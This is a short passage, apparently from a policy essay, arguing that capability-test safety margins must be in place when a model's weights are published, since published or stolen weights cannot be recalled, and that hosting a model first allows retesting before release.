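Retesting a model every six months can show that a risk is growing, but it reduces the risk only if the developer can act on the result. Under the Code, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

The whole margin therefore has to be in place on the day of publication. In the last row of the table, which covers this case, the margin is 38 points even if gains fade quickly, because uncertainty keeps accumulating. If gains don't fade, no margin on that test is large enough. The same applies to stolen weights.

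A developer can learn more before releasing a model's weights by hosting the model first. Samwald and colleagues suggest this as a safety measure, with developers initially keeping a model's parameters private or expanding access gradually. Over six months of hosted use, the developer could rerun its tests with each new scaffold and delay the release if the score was still rising. Hosted users can't retrain the model freely, so the developer would have to try extensive fine-tuning itself before releasing the weights.
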